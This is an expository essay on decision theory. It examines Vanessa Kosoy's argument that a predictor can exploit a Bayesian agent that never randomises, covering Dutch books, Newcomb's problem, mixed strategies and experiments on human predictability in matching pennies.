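# Can a Predictor Exploit a Bayesian Agent That Never Randomises? The Dutch-Book Argument and Its Replies

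## Background: bets, credences and the classical Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept individually but that together lose them money whatever happens. Philosophers use it as a test of rationality, reasoning that if a bookmaker can build one from someone's opinions, something is wrong with those opinions. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy arrived at the idea independently in the late 1920s, and both concluded that degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. A Bayesian agent obeys these laws and chooses whatever does best on average according to its own probabilities. Vanessa Kosoy has argued that even this agent can lose bet after bet if its opponent can predict its choices. Judging her argument requires a little probability theory and decision theory.

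### Credences, updating and policies

A credence is an agent's probability for a proposition, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Ramsey rejected measuring credences by introspection because people often have no feeling about the things they are surest of. He looked instead at how far a person would act on a belief, which bets can measure numerically.

Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, sets out de Finetti's form of the measurement. The agent names a number q for some event before the other party chooses a stake S, which can be positive or negative. The agent then pays q × S in return for S if the event occurs, so it buys the bet if S is positive and sells it if S is negative. It would name a low number if it knew it would be buying and a high one if it knew it would be selling. Because it doesn't know which it will be doing, it does best to name the number it believes.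 Gillies wants the stakes to be small relative to the agent's wealth but large enough to be worth some thought. At that scale, a dollar can stand for a unit of utility, the measure of how much an agent values an outcome.

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a ticket might cost $3 and pay $10 if it rains tomorrow. An agent whose credence in rain is 0.4 expects a net gain of 0.4 × $7 − 0.6 × $3 = $1 from buying it, so buying is better than doing nothing.

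The agent starts with a prior, its probabilities before it has observed anything, and updates by conditionalization as evidence comes in. When it learns E, its new credence in H is its old credence in H and E together, divided by its old credence in E. Suppose the agent has a coin that is either fair or double-headed, with a prior of 0.5 for each. It tosses the coin once and sees heads. Its prior credence was 0.5 in "double-headed, and heads" and 0.25 in "fair, and heads", so its credence that the coin is double-headed rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. Its credence that the next toss will land heads rises from 0.75 to about 0.83.

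An agent that acts more than once needs a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every history. A history is everything the agent has done and observed so far. "Bet on heads first, then bet on whatever came up last" is a policy. It is deterministic because it fixes one action for each history. A Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected utility under the agent's prior, updated on its observations.

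### The theorem and its converse

A standard bet on a proposition has a stake S and a price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines the betting quotient q as the price divided by the stake, so the buyer gains S − qS if the proposition is true and loses qS if it is false. When q equals the agent's credence, the expected gain is q(S − qS) − (1 − q)qS, which is zero for both buyer and seller. According to the Dutch book argument, the agent should therefore find either side of the bet acceptable at that price.

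*Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an online introduction, illustrates inconsistent credences with a drinker who has credence 0.30 that he will finish ten eggnogs and 0.75 that he will pass out first. Exactly one of these must happen, but his credences add up to 1.05. A friend charges him $0.30 for a ticket that pays $1 if he finishes and $0.75 for a ticket that pays $1 if he passes out first. He pays $1.05 in total and exactly one ticket pays $1, so he loses $0.05 whatever happens. If his credences had added up to less than 1, say 0.30 and 0.60, the friend would have bought both tickets from him for $0.90 and collected $1.

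The Dutch book theorem generalises the example. The probability axioms require that no credence is negative, that a logical truth has credence 1, and that the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in each when A and B cannot both be true. If an agent's betting quotients break any of these axioms, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a net loss to one side. De Finetti (1937) worked the theory out at length in *La prévision*, and his word "coherent" is now the usual term for credences that allow no such set of bets.

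By itself the theorem is a weak reason to be coherent, since coherent agents might be just as exposed. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman closed that gap in 1955, each independently proving the converse: if the betting quotients obey the axioms, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. Gillies gives a short proof for the case of n events of which exactly one will occur. Let the agent's credences in them be q₁ to qₙ, adding up to 1, and let the bookmaker choose any stakes S₁ to Sₙ, positive or negative. If event i occurs, the bookmaker has taken in all the prices and paid out one prize:

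Gᵢ = (q₁S₁ + … + qₙSₙ) − Sᵢ

Multiply each gain by the agent's credence in the event that produces it, and add the results:

q₁G₁ + … + qₙGₙ = (q₁S₁ + … + qₙSₙ) − (q₁S₁ + … + qₙSₙ) = 0

The left side is the bookmaker's expected gain, calculated with the agent's own probabilities. An average of positive numbers cannot be zero, so in at least one case the bookmaker does not gain. For example, if the drinker corrects his credences to 0.30 and 0.70, his friend gains 0.7(S₂ − S₁) if the drinker finishes and 0.3(S₁ − S₂) if he passes out. Whatever the stakes, if one of these amounts is positive, the other is negative.

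A second Dutch book works against agents who update in some way other than conditionalization. In the same online introduction, the drinker has credence 0.5 that the party will switch to cider, and credence 0.9 that he will finish ten drinks if it does. But once the cider arrives, he is disposed to lower the second credence to 0.7 without further evidence. The friend sells him two tickets. The first costs $0.10 and pays $0.20 if there is cider. The second costs $0.90 and pays $1 if he finishes, with a refund if there is no cider. If there is no cider, he loses $0.10. If there is, he makes $0.10 on the first ticket, but then sells a $1 ticket on finishing for $0.70 after paying $0.90 for the same bet, so he again ends $0.10 down. To set this up, the friend must know beforehand which way the drinker's credence will move, so the classical theory already involves a little prediction.

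These results describe what could happen to an agent, so an incoherent agent need not lose any money. It can decline to bet, and, as the philosopher Alan Hájek has stressed, it would make a sure profit if the bookmaker took the other side of every bet in the book. The limits of the results matter more for coherent agents. The proofs by Kemeny and Lehman cover finitely many bets, all at the agent's own odds, and a "sure loss" in their sense is a loss in every possible case. Suppose the friend knows that the drinker will finish. He buys the ticket on finishing from the drinker for $0.30 and collects $1. The drinker's credences of 0.30 and 0.70 were coherent, but he has lost $0.70. This does not contradict the converse, because he would have gained $0.30 by passing out. The converse also does not limit how often he can lose in this way to people who know more than he does. Some definitions exclude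 such opponents. *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller, 2022), for example, counts a set of bets as a Dutch book only if the bookmaker has no evidence that the bettor lacks.

### Newcomb's problem and two kinds of expected utility

Decision theorists already had an opponent who knows what the agent is going to do. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that made this predictor famous, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing, and the agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it foresaw that the agent would take both. To prevent evasion, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 magazine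 column that consists mostly of Nozick's comments, adds a rule that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor foresees that the agent will let a random event decide. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in with solutions, 89 would have taken one box and 37 both. Later writers often call the predictor Omega. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy describes Omega as so powerful that it can simulate the player, which is possible in principle because brains follow physical laws.

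The problem is hard because "expected utility" has two readings, and here they disagree. Let the states S be the possible conditions of the world that bear on the outcome, such as "the million is in the box", and let U(A, S) be the utility of doing A in state S. Causal expected utility weights each state by the agent's plain credence in it:

EU_causal(A) = Σ P(S) × U(A, S)

The choice of act does not revise these credences, so the formula is sound only for states that the act cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces this version to David Lewis, whose states are full hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. Evidential expected utility, which Armendt credits to Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965, uses the credence in each state conditional on the act:

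EU_evidential(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A, S)

P(S | A) is the credence the agent would have in S if it learned that it does A. Learning A can change the agent's credence in S even if A has no influence on S. With the coin of unknown make, a first toss of heads raised the credence in heads on the second toss, though the first toss does not affect the second.

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through Newcomb's problem for an agent who is 95 per cent confident in the forecast. Given that the agent takes one box, its credence that the million is there is 0.95, so the evidential expected utility is 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000. Given that it takes both, that credence is 0.05, so the expected utility is 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. The evidential formula therefore favours taking one box, and it does so whenever the predictor's reliability is above 0.5005. The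 causal formula uses the same credence p that the million is there for both acts. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of p.

Those who take one box argue that people who did so nearly always left with a million. Those who take both reply that the money was in the box or absent before anyone chose, and that a friend who could see inside would advise taking both in either case. Nozick supported this causal reasoning with a story about a man who does not know which of two men was his father. One of the two carried a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines its carriers to scholarship. The son would rather be a scholar than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because choosing scholarship would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called the son's reasoning wild, since no choice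 of career can change who his father was. He added that a clear case does not settle an unclear one merely by resembling it. Schwarz reports that after more than fifty years philosophers have reached no consensus.

When the agent's choice provides no evidence about the state, P(S | A) equals P(S) and the two formulas give the same answer. This is true of most everyday bets, but it may not be true of a bet offered by a predictor.

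### The standard bet

The running example is a simple bet. The predictor asks the agent a yes-or-no question, and the agent may bet $1 on yes, bet $1 on no, or abstain. The agent wins $1.10 if it bets on the right answer and loses its $1 if it bets on the wrong one.

| | The answer is yes | The answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Bet yes | +$1.10 | −$1.00 |
| Bet no | −$1.00 | +$1.10 |
| Abstain | $0 | $0 |

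A ticket on either side costs $1 and pays $2.10 if it wins, so its betting quotient is about 0.476. A commercial bookmaker sets quotients that add up to more than 1 and profits from the excess. Here they add up to about 0.952, so the terms favour the agent.

Suppose the agent's credence in yes is 0.6 whichever option it chooses. Betting yes then has an expected value of 0.6 × $1.10 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.26, betting no has 0.4 × $1.10 − 0.6 × $1 = −$0.16, and abstaining has zero. The causal and evidential formulas both give these values.

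The predictor can repeat the offer with a new question each time, and the agent learns the right answer after each round. A history is then the list of past questions, bets and answers. Over two rounds with fixed questions, a deterministic policy consists of a first move and a second move for each of the two possible answers to the first question. With three moves available at each point, there are 27 such policies.

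## The argument step by step: why the agent accepts every bet and loses it

Kosoy made the argument in an online comment, at a time when she called her alternative to Bayesian decision-making "quasi-Bayesianism". She names the agent Alice and the predictor Omega. In steps, the argument is:

1. A Bayes-optimal policy can always be deterministic, so the agent never randomises.
2. At least one side of any bet has non-negative expected utility, so an agent that may choose its side always accepts.
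3. The predictor knows more than the agent about the questions, and it can predict what the agent will choose.
4. The predictor can therefore offer only bets on which the agent will pick the wrong side.

The agent then accepts and loses every bet, for as long as the predictor keeps offering them. Kosoy adds that the agent may know, in some sense, that the predictor is cheating it, but she sees no way for a Bayesian to use that knowledge as a reason to refuse.

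The word "can" in the first step matters because the agent could also randomise when its best options tie. It never expects to do better by tossing a coin than by taking its best option, but in a tie it expects to do just as well. Kosoy's target is an agent that breaks ties by a fixed rule.

The argument also assumes independence, meaning that the true answer to a question does not depend on how the agent bets. The predictor keeps a stock of questions and, without changing any answers, asks one that it expects the agent to get wrong. The stock has to contain such a question, because an agent that knew all the answers would collect $1.10 a round.

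### Why the agent never abstains

Let p be the agent's credence in yes once it has heard the question. In the standard bet, its two ways of betting have these expected values:

Bet yes: 1.1p − (1 − p) = 2.1p − 1

Bet no: 1.1(1 − p) − p = 2.1(1 − p) − 1

The two values add up to $0.10 whatever p is, so the better side is always worth at least $0.05, which is more than the $0 from abstaining. The agent expects to gain least when p is 0.5, where each side is worth $0.05. At p = 0.9, betting yes is worth $0.89.

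The proof does not depend on how the agent arrived at p. The agent may have studied the subject for years or guessed, and it may have taken the predictor's motives into account. Once it has settled on a single credence, one of the two bets looks better to it than abstaining.

Kosoy's second step needs a small repair because it covers every bet, including those on less generous terms. For an agent with credence p, buying a ticket with stake S and betting quotient q is worth (p − q)S, and selling it is worth (q − p)S. These amounts are opposites, so at least one of them is zero or more, as Kosoy's step requires. But if p equals q, both are zero, and the agent loses nothing by abstaining. An agent with credence 0.5 is in this position when the bet offers a $1 prize for a $1 stake.

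The extra ten cents in the standard bet remove the tie, though a single cent would be enough. If a winning bet earns w dollars and a losing one costs $1, the expected values of the two sides add up to w − 1, so the better side is worth at least (w − 1)/2, which is positive whenever w is above 1. A risk-averse agent might want more than this before betting. A perfect predictor could then shrink the stakes or raise the prize, which it never has to pay.

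### Six losing rounds

A simple example is an agent that uses Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. The agent assumes that each answer is yes with some fixed but unknown chance, independently of the other answers, and initially treats every value of that chance as equally likely. If k of the first n answers were yes, its credence that the next one will be yes is (k + 1)/(n + 2). It bets on the likelier answer, and on yes if the two are equally likely.

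The predictor knows this rule and has plenty of questions of both kinds, which the agent cannot tell apart. Before each round, the predictor works out which way the agent will bet and picks a question with the opposite answer.

| Round | Credence in yes | Bet | Expected gain | Answer | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | yes | +$0.05 | no | −$1.00 |
| 2 | 1/3 | no | +$0.40 | yes | −$1.00 |
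| 3 | 1/2 | yes | +$0.05 | no | −$1.00 |
| 4 | 2/5 | no | +$0.26 | yes | −$1.00 |
| 5 | 1/2 | yes | +$0.05 | no | −$1.00 |
| 6 | 3/7 | no | +$0.20 | yes | −$1.00 |

The expected gains add up to $1.01, but the agent has lost $6. The same pattern continues if the game goes on. Before every odd-numbered round, the agent has seen equally many yeses and noes, so its credence is 1/2 and it bets yes. Before every even-numbered round, it has seen one more no than yes, so it bets no. After a hundred rounds, its expected gains add up to about $7, but it has lost $100.

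The agent's credences are not especially bad, since they approach 1/2 and half the answers are yes. Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), applies Laplace's rule to the same alternating sequence and judges the result a reasonable approximation, even though the agent's prior did not allow for a fixed pattern. That judgement is fair if the agent only has to forecast the proportion of yeses. But in the betting game, an agent with these credences loses every round, because the predictor only needs to know which side of 1/2 each credence falls on, or how the agent breaks a tie.

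The method works on any deterministic policy that always bets. The predictor looks up the policy's first bet and arranges for the opposite answer, then does the same for each later bet, given the answers so far. Over six rounds there are 64 possible sequences of answers, and each such policy loses all six bets on exactly one of them. The agent above had given its losing sequence a probability of 1 in 140. If it had noticed the alternation and begun to bet on it, the predictor would have stopped alternating, so it is doubtful how much learning can help.

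### When the predictor has few questions to choose from

In that run the predictor could always find a question with the answer it needed. Gelb works out a case in which it has only two questions each round and must ask one of them. The agent, whom she calls Bob, has credence 0.5 in yes for each question, and the four combinations of answers are equally likely. The predictor knows the answers and how Bob would bet on each question. Suppose he would bet yes on either:

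| Answer to question 1 | Answer to question 2 | Question the predictor asks | Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | either | +$1.10 |
| yes | no | 2 | −$1.00 |
| no | yes | 1 | −$1.00 |
| no | no | either | −$1.00 |

Bob wins only if he would have been right on both questions, which has a probability of 1/4. His expected payoff is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475 a round. Every other pair of bets has the same expected payoff, because each pair is right on both questions in exactly one of the four cases. Yet whichever question Bob hears, and whatever his credence in yes, he expects to gain at least $0.05 from one side of the bet.

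With n independent questions to choose from, the agent wins only if it would have been right on all of them, so its expected payoff is

1.1/2ⁿ − (1 − 1/2ⁿ) = 2.1/2ⁿ − 1

For n = 1 this is the $0.05 that the agent expects, since a predictor with only one question has no choice to make. For three questions it is about −$0.74, and for ten it is within a cent of −$1. An agent that knows more can still lose if the predictor has enough questions. If the agent is right on each question with probability a, independently of the others, the payoff is 2.1aⁿ − 1. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time makes less than a cent a round against a predictor with seven questions, and loses about $0.10 a round against one with eight.

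Bob loses an average of $0.475 per round, but he wins $1.10 in a quarter of the rounds. If the questions are new each time, he has about an 8 per cent chance of being ahead after ten rounds and less than a one-in-a-million chance after a hundred. Gelb describes the loss as guaranteed, which is practically true in the long run but not true of any particular round.

Even the Laplace agent, which loses every round, has not accepted a Dutch book in the classical sense. Each of the six bets in the table would have paid $1.10 if the answer had been different, and the predictor made the loss certain by the way it selected them.

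Some writers use the term "Dutch book" more loosely. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, devised a related scheme and would call it a Dutch book if the predictor never erred. To answer the complaint that a bookmaker in a genuine Dutch book should not know more than the bettor, they had a third party make the prediction, set everything up and hand it to the bookmaker without revealing what it had done. Here, too, a third party could choose the question and pass it to a bookmaker who knows neither the answer nor the agent's habits, and the agent would lose just as much.

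### How good the predictor has to be

Real predictors make mistakes. Suppose the predictor knows the answers and has both kinds of question to hand, but foresees the agent's bet correctly only with probability a. It wins $1 when it is right about the bet and pays $1.10 when it is wrong, so its expected gain is

a − 1.1(1 − a) = 2.1a − 1.1

This is positive if a is above 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4 per cent. A predictor that guessed the agent's bets by tossing a coin would lose $0.05 a round.

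The predictor can reduce the accuracy it needs by offering a smaller prize. For a prize of w dollars, its accuracy must exceed w/(1 + w), which approaches 50 per cent as w approaches 1. A predictor that is right 51 per cent of the time could offer $1.03 and still profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer reach the same result for their own scheme. A seller who predicts even slightly better than chance can profit by setting suitable terms, so only a completely unpredictable agent is safe.

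The predictor's task is harder if it can also be wrong about the answer. The agent then loses whenever the predictor is right about both the answer and the bet, or wrong about both. If the two kinds of error are independent and the predictor is 75 per cent accurate on each, the agent loses 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 per cent of the time, well above the threshold. If the predictor is only 60 per cent accurate on each, the agent loses 52 per cent of the time, and the predictor falls just short of breaking even with a $1.10 prize.

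People are often predictable enough for a predictor to exploit them. Much of the evidence comes from matching pennies, a game in which two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The standard bet has the same structure when the predictor has both questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no. The agent chooses yes or no, the predictor chooses one of the two kinds of question, and the predictor wins if the agent's choice differs from the correct answer.

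In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger built a machine at Bell Laboratories that played matching pennies against his colleagues. According to *On Hagelbarger’s and Shannon’s matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020), the machine distinguished eight situations by whether it had won or lost each of the last two plays and whether it had repeated or switched its choice between them. For each situation, it kept a running count of whether repeating or switching would have won. It always followed the count if it had won the last two times in that situation, usually followed it if it had won one of them, and chose at random if it had lost both.

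Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) report in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* that this machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays. That is 53.3 per cent, slightly above the threshold for the standard bet. If it had collected $1 for each win and paid $1.10 for each loss, it would have finished about $183 ahead.

Claude Shannon, a colleague of Hagelbarger's, built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. It beat Hagelbarger's by about 55 to 45 over several thousand games. Breazu and colleagues wrote software versions of both, and the simpler one won all ten of their 200-play matches. Although Kosoy's predictor is very sophisticated, a predictor does not have to be more complicated than the agent it exploits.

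Tian and colleagues wrote a modern program for the game. It estimates how many steps ahead a player is reasoning ("she will expect me to repeat my last choice, so I should switch") and how this changes after a win or a loss. Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against it, and it beat 27 of them. They also each played 150 rounds against a program that chose at random, without knowing that the two programs differed, and those scores stayed close to level. The predicting program clearly found patterns, but the number of matches it won is weak evidence about the threshold, because it could win a match with 76 rounds out of 150 (50.7 per cent) and still lose money at $1.10 to $1.

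Results from rock-paper-scissors allow a closer estimate. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2020), Wang, Huang and colleagues paid 52 students to play 300 rounds each against a program that ran several simple predictors. Each predictor looked back over a different number of past moves, and the program followed whichever had done best in the last few rounds. It beat more than 95 per cent of the students. In the main version, which 41 of them played, it averaged about 37 more wins than losses. If a third of the rounds were ties, it won about 59 per cent of the rest. Against one student it won 198 rounds and lost 47.

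A much larger sample comes from a rock-paper-scissors program on a public website. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that by October 2020 it had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 per cent more often than it lost, which means it won roughly 62 per cent of the rounds that were not ties. Because it ran on a server, the program could have cheated by looking at the player's move before making its own, so the blogger James Stanley tested it with a script that played 6,000 random moves. Wins, losses and ties each made up about a third of the rounds, as they should if the program was only exploiting patterns in players' moves.

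The same weakness appears when researchers model play after the fact. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) fitted models to 129,087 rock-paper-scissors choices by 411 people playing against simple bots. Every fitted model predicted people's moves in games held back for testing substantially better than the one-in-three baseline. When language models played the same bots, the strongest won more often than people did, mainly because they found the bots' patterns sooner.

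These players differ from Kosoy's agent in ways that mostly strengthen her case. They were free to randomise and had a reason to be hard to predict, yet most of them still fell into patterns. An agent that settles everything by a fixed rule is easier to predict. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, if the agent is a deterministic program and the predictor has its source code, the predictor can foresee its behaviour perfectly. No statistics are needed in that case. The experiments don't show, however, how predictable people are when they bet on questions of fact, where their knowledge matters as well as their habits.

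### Why suspicion doesn't help

An obvious reply to Kosoy is that the agent should be suspicious of a bet offered by someone who knows the answers and wants its money. A Bayesian can treat the offer itself as evidence, and this gives it a good reason to refuse when the bookmaker picks the side.

Suppose the bookmaker offers only a bet on yes, at $1.10 to $1, and the agent's credence in yes was 0.6 before the offer. At that credence the bet is worth $0.26. But the agent thinks it as likely as not that the bookmaker knows the answer. A bookmaker who knew would make the offer only if the answer was no, and one who didn't know would make it anyway. The probability of the offer is therefore 0.5 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. By conditionalization, the agent's credence in yes falls to

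(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.43

The bet is now worth −$0.10, and the agent refuses it on ordinary Bayesian grounds.

Economists have turned this kind of caution into no-trade theorems, the best known of which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982. Applied to a bet, these theorems concern two people who start with the same prior, want only to make money and differ only in what they have learned since. If it is common knowledge between them that both are willing to bet (each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on), neither can expect to gain. One person's winnings are the other's losses, so under the shared prior their expected gains, averaged over all the situations in which both would accept, sum to zero and cannot both be positive.

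The standard bet is different because the agent picks the side. If the suspicious agent above could bet either way with the same credences, it would bet no rather than abstain, because its credence in no is now 0.57 and it would expect to gain $0.20. Further evidence about the predictor would change p again, but one side would still be worth at least $0.05, because the proof holds for every p.

Bob plans to bet yes on either question, but then it occurs to him that the predictor has foreseen this. The question he hears has the answer no in three of the four cases in the table, so he raises his credence in no to 0.75. A bet on no now seems to be worth $0.575, and he switches. But a predictor that foresaw the switch will have looked for a question with the answer yes, so his expected payoff is still −$0.475. If he allows for that too, he goes back to betting yes. However many times he repeats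 this reasoning, the predictor needs to foresee only his final bet.

Abstaining is best by Bob's lights only if he thinks he would probably lose whichever way he bet. His credence in yes would have to be below 0.476 if he bet yes, and his credence in no would have to be below 0.476 if he bet no. A single credence p cannot meet both conditions, because p and 1 − p add up to 1, so his credences must vary with his own choice. For that, it is enough that his bet is correlated with the answer to the question he hears. The predictor's way of selecting questions creates this correlation without his bet influencing anything, and only the evidential formula, not the causal one, takes it into account. Gelb's conclusion that Bob must either lose or accept an odd causal structure in which his bet influences the answer is therefore too strong.

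The no-trade theorem helps to show where the agent goes wrong. The agent and the predictor both bet willingly, and whatever one wins the other loses, so they must be using different probabilities to value the bet at the moment of choice. The Laplace agent's probabilities differ from the predictor's because its prior treats the answers as tosses of a biased coin and leaves out the predictor. An agent that fully believes in the predictor's skill expects to lose once it has placed its bet, but if it uses the causal formula, it disregards that expectation while it is choosing.

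## Why expected utility never calls for a coin

If the agent tossed a fair coin that the predictor could not foresee, it would win half its bets on average, whichever questions it faced. Kosoy's first premise is that a Bayesian agent never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy is always at least as good by the agent's own estimate. The proof assumes that the agent's credences about the answer stay the same whichever option it considers, which is doubtful when the other party is a predictor.

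### The proof

Suppose the agent can choose among acts A₁ to Aₙ and lets a randomising device select act Aᵢ with probability rᵢ. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and they call a definite choice of one act a pure strategy. In each state S, the mixture yields the average of the acts' utilities in that state. Weighting the states by the agent's credences gives

EU(mixture) = Σ P(S) × [r₁U(A₁, S) + … + rₙU(Aₙ, S)] = r₁EU(A₁) + … + rₙEU(Aₙ)

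The second step only changes the order of addition. The value of the mixture is therefore a weighted average of the acts' values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest only if every act the device might select is tied for best.

At a credence of 0.6 in yes, betting yes is worth $0.26 and betting no is worth −$0.16. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them is worth the average, $0.05. Using a coin weighted nine to one towards yes is worth about $0.22, still less than betting yes.

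The same reasoning covers whole policies. An agent that tosses a fair coin between yes and no in each of two rounds behaves as if it had picked one of eight deterministic policies at random before it started. Its expected utility is the average over the eight, so one of them must do at least as well without a coin. The general result is Kuhn's theorem, which holds as long as the agent remembers what it has done and seen.

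Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, states a more general condition. Let V(δ) be the value that a decision rule assigns to an option δ, which may be pure or mixed. V is convex if, for any two options and any r between 0 and 1,

V(rδ₁ + (1 − r)δ₂) ≤ rV(δ₁) + (1 − r)V(δ₂)

A measure of value is convex if a mixture of two options is never worth more than the average of their separate values. Under expected utility, the mixture is worth exactly that average. An argument that randomising is strictly better must therefore use a measure that is not convex, such as ranking options by their worst case. This ranking puts a fair coin above either bet, because each bet can lose $1 while the coin has an expected gain of $0.05 whichever answer is right.

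The proof assumes that the device is independent of the answer. A "coin" that came up yes exactly when the answer was yes would be worth $1.10 a toss, but it would give information about the question. The proof also assumes that P(S) is the same for every option, pure or mixed.

### What a tie permits

Expected utility theory never requires an agent to toss a coin, but it permits a toss when options tie. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, adds that an agent who tosses in a tie has nothing to regret afterwards, since the act the coin selects is worth the same as the toss. If the agent strictly preferred the toss to one of the acts the coin might select, it would be disappointed whenever that act came up and would want to toss again.

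Permission to randomise when options tie would have helped the agent that used Laplace's rule in only three of its six losing rounds. In rounds 1, 3 and 5, it broke a tie by betting yes, and it could have tossed a private coin instead without lowering its expected utility. The predictor could not have exploited it in those rounds, and it would have gained $0.05 on average in each. In rounds 2, 4 and 6, it strictly preferred to bet no and would still have lost $1 each time. Its expected result over the six rounds would have improved from −$6 to −$2.85.

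Unless the two bets tie in expected value, the agent expects to do worse by tossing a coin than by taking the better bet. At a credence of 0.51, betting yes is worth $0.071 and tossing the coin $0.05. The agent would have to give up about two cents for a protection that has no value in its calculation.

### Optimal against an equilibrium, but not part of one

A more promising reply, which Kosoy considers to her own argument, is to give the agent a prior that keeps it at the tie. The prior comes from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. In the standard bet, the players are the agent and the predictor.

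If the predictor asks questions whose answer is yes as often as questions whose answer is no, either bet gains the agent $0.05 on average. If the agent bets yes half the time and no half the time, it gains $0.05 on average from either kind of question, so the predictor has no reason to favour one. These two strategies are therefore in equilibrium, and no other pair is. The agent gains on average because the bet's terms favour it, so the predictor would do better not to play.

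Suppose the agent's prior is the predictor's strategy in this equilibrium, so the agent expects each answer to be yes with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Every policy that always bets is then Bayes-optimal, but these policies perform very differently against a predictor that knows which one the agent uses and cannot foresee how the agent's coin will land.

| Policy | Expected gain per round under the agent's prior | Expected gain per round against the predictor |
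|---|---|---|
| Always bet yes | +$0.05 | −$1.00 |
| Alternate between yes and no | +$0.05 | −$1.00 |
| Bet yes with probability 3/4 | +$0.05 | −$0.475 |
| Bet yes with probability 1/2 | +$0.05 | +$0.05 |

The agent that always bets yes will hear only questions whose answer is no. After a hundred rounds it has lost $100. Its credence in yes for the next round is still 1/2, because under its prior the past answers carry no information about the next one.

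This is what Kosoy means when she says that Bayes-optimality underspecifies the policy. The policy that her own theory recommends is Bayes-optimal for a suitable equilibrium prior, but so is "always yes". A policy that is a best reply to the predictor's equilibrium strategy need not be part of an equilibrium, because the predictor's strategy must also be a best reply to that policy.

Zollman finds the same gap in game theory. A player who knows that the others are playing their parts of a mixed equilibrium has no positive reason to play their own part. He uses matching pennies, where Ann wins if the coins match, to illustrate what holds an equilibrium together. If Ann moves from 50 to 75 per cent heads and Bob's belief about her strategy stays accurate, he will play tails every time and she will lose three times in four. Zollman then asks why Ann should expect Bob to know that she has changed.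 This is a fair objection for ordinary opponents, but Kosoy's predictor would know. The agent's prior omits this, because it describes which questions the predictor asks but not how they would change if the agent's policy changed.

### Unpredictable without a coin

Kosoy mentions that tiny random disturbances in the agent's beliefs might justify randomising. The game theorist John Harsanyi had proved a similar theorem, known as purification, about disturbances in payoffs. In the standard bet, an agent with a credence of 1/2 might also have a slight whim, worth a fraction of a cent, that favours yes on some occasions and no on others. It then maximises expected utility by betting on the side the whim favours, so it never randomises. But if the whims are evenly divided and the predictor cannot observe them, the agent's bets are as hard to predict as coin tosses.

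The mathematicians Richard Bellman and David Blackwell had found a similar result for poker in 1949. In a simplified version that Zollman describes, one player holds a hidden card with a number between 0 and 1 and may bet $2 or nothing. The opponent's card is face up. If it shows 0.5, the best strategy is to bluff with half of all losing cards. The player can do this without a coin by bluffing whenever the hidden card is below 0.25. Although this rule is deterministic, an opponent who cannot see the card cannot tell a bluff from a good hand.

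Zollman concludes that such players benefit from being unpredictable to others, and that being uncertain about their own actions has no value in itself. Kosoy's agent can benefit in this way only if the predictor lacks some information about it, because a predictor that knows the agent's program and everything it observes can also predict its arbitrary choices. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which discusses randomising in Newcomb's problem, makes a similar point about people. Someone who "randomises" by a mental routine, rather than an unpredictable physical process, may be easier to predict than they think.

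Many game theorists do not think that players in a mixed equilibrium randomise. In a lecture-slide example about burglars and house alarms, Battigalli (2026, *Game Theory*) treats the equilibrium probabilities as the fractions of owners who switch their alarms on and of thieves who attempt a burglary. Each person makes a definite choice. Thieves who know only the fractions cannot exploit this, but a thief who could tell which owners had left their alarms off would rob only those houses. Kosoy's predictor likewise knows what each agent will choose, so a population of agents split evenly between "always yes" and "always no" would lose every bet.

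### Icard's two reasons to randomise

Icard accepts the proof from convexity and asks when randomising could still be rational. He assumes that the agent's choice has no causal influence on the state, and he excludes opponents who learn the agent's strategy before choosing their own. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors first learns the agent's probability of playing each move, the agent's best strategy is obviously to play all three with equal probability. Icard considers this case trivial because the agent's choice of strategy determines what the opponent does.

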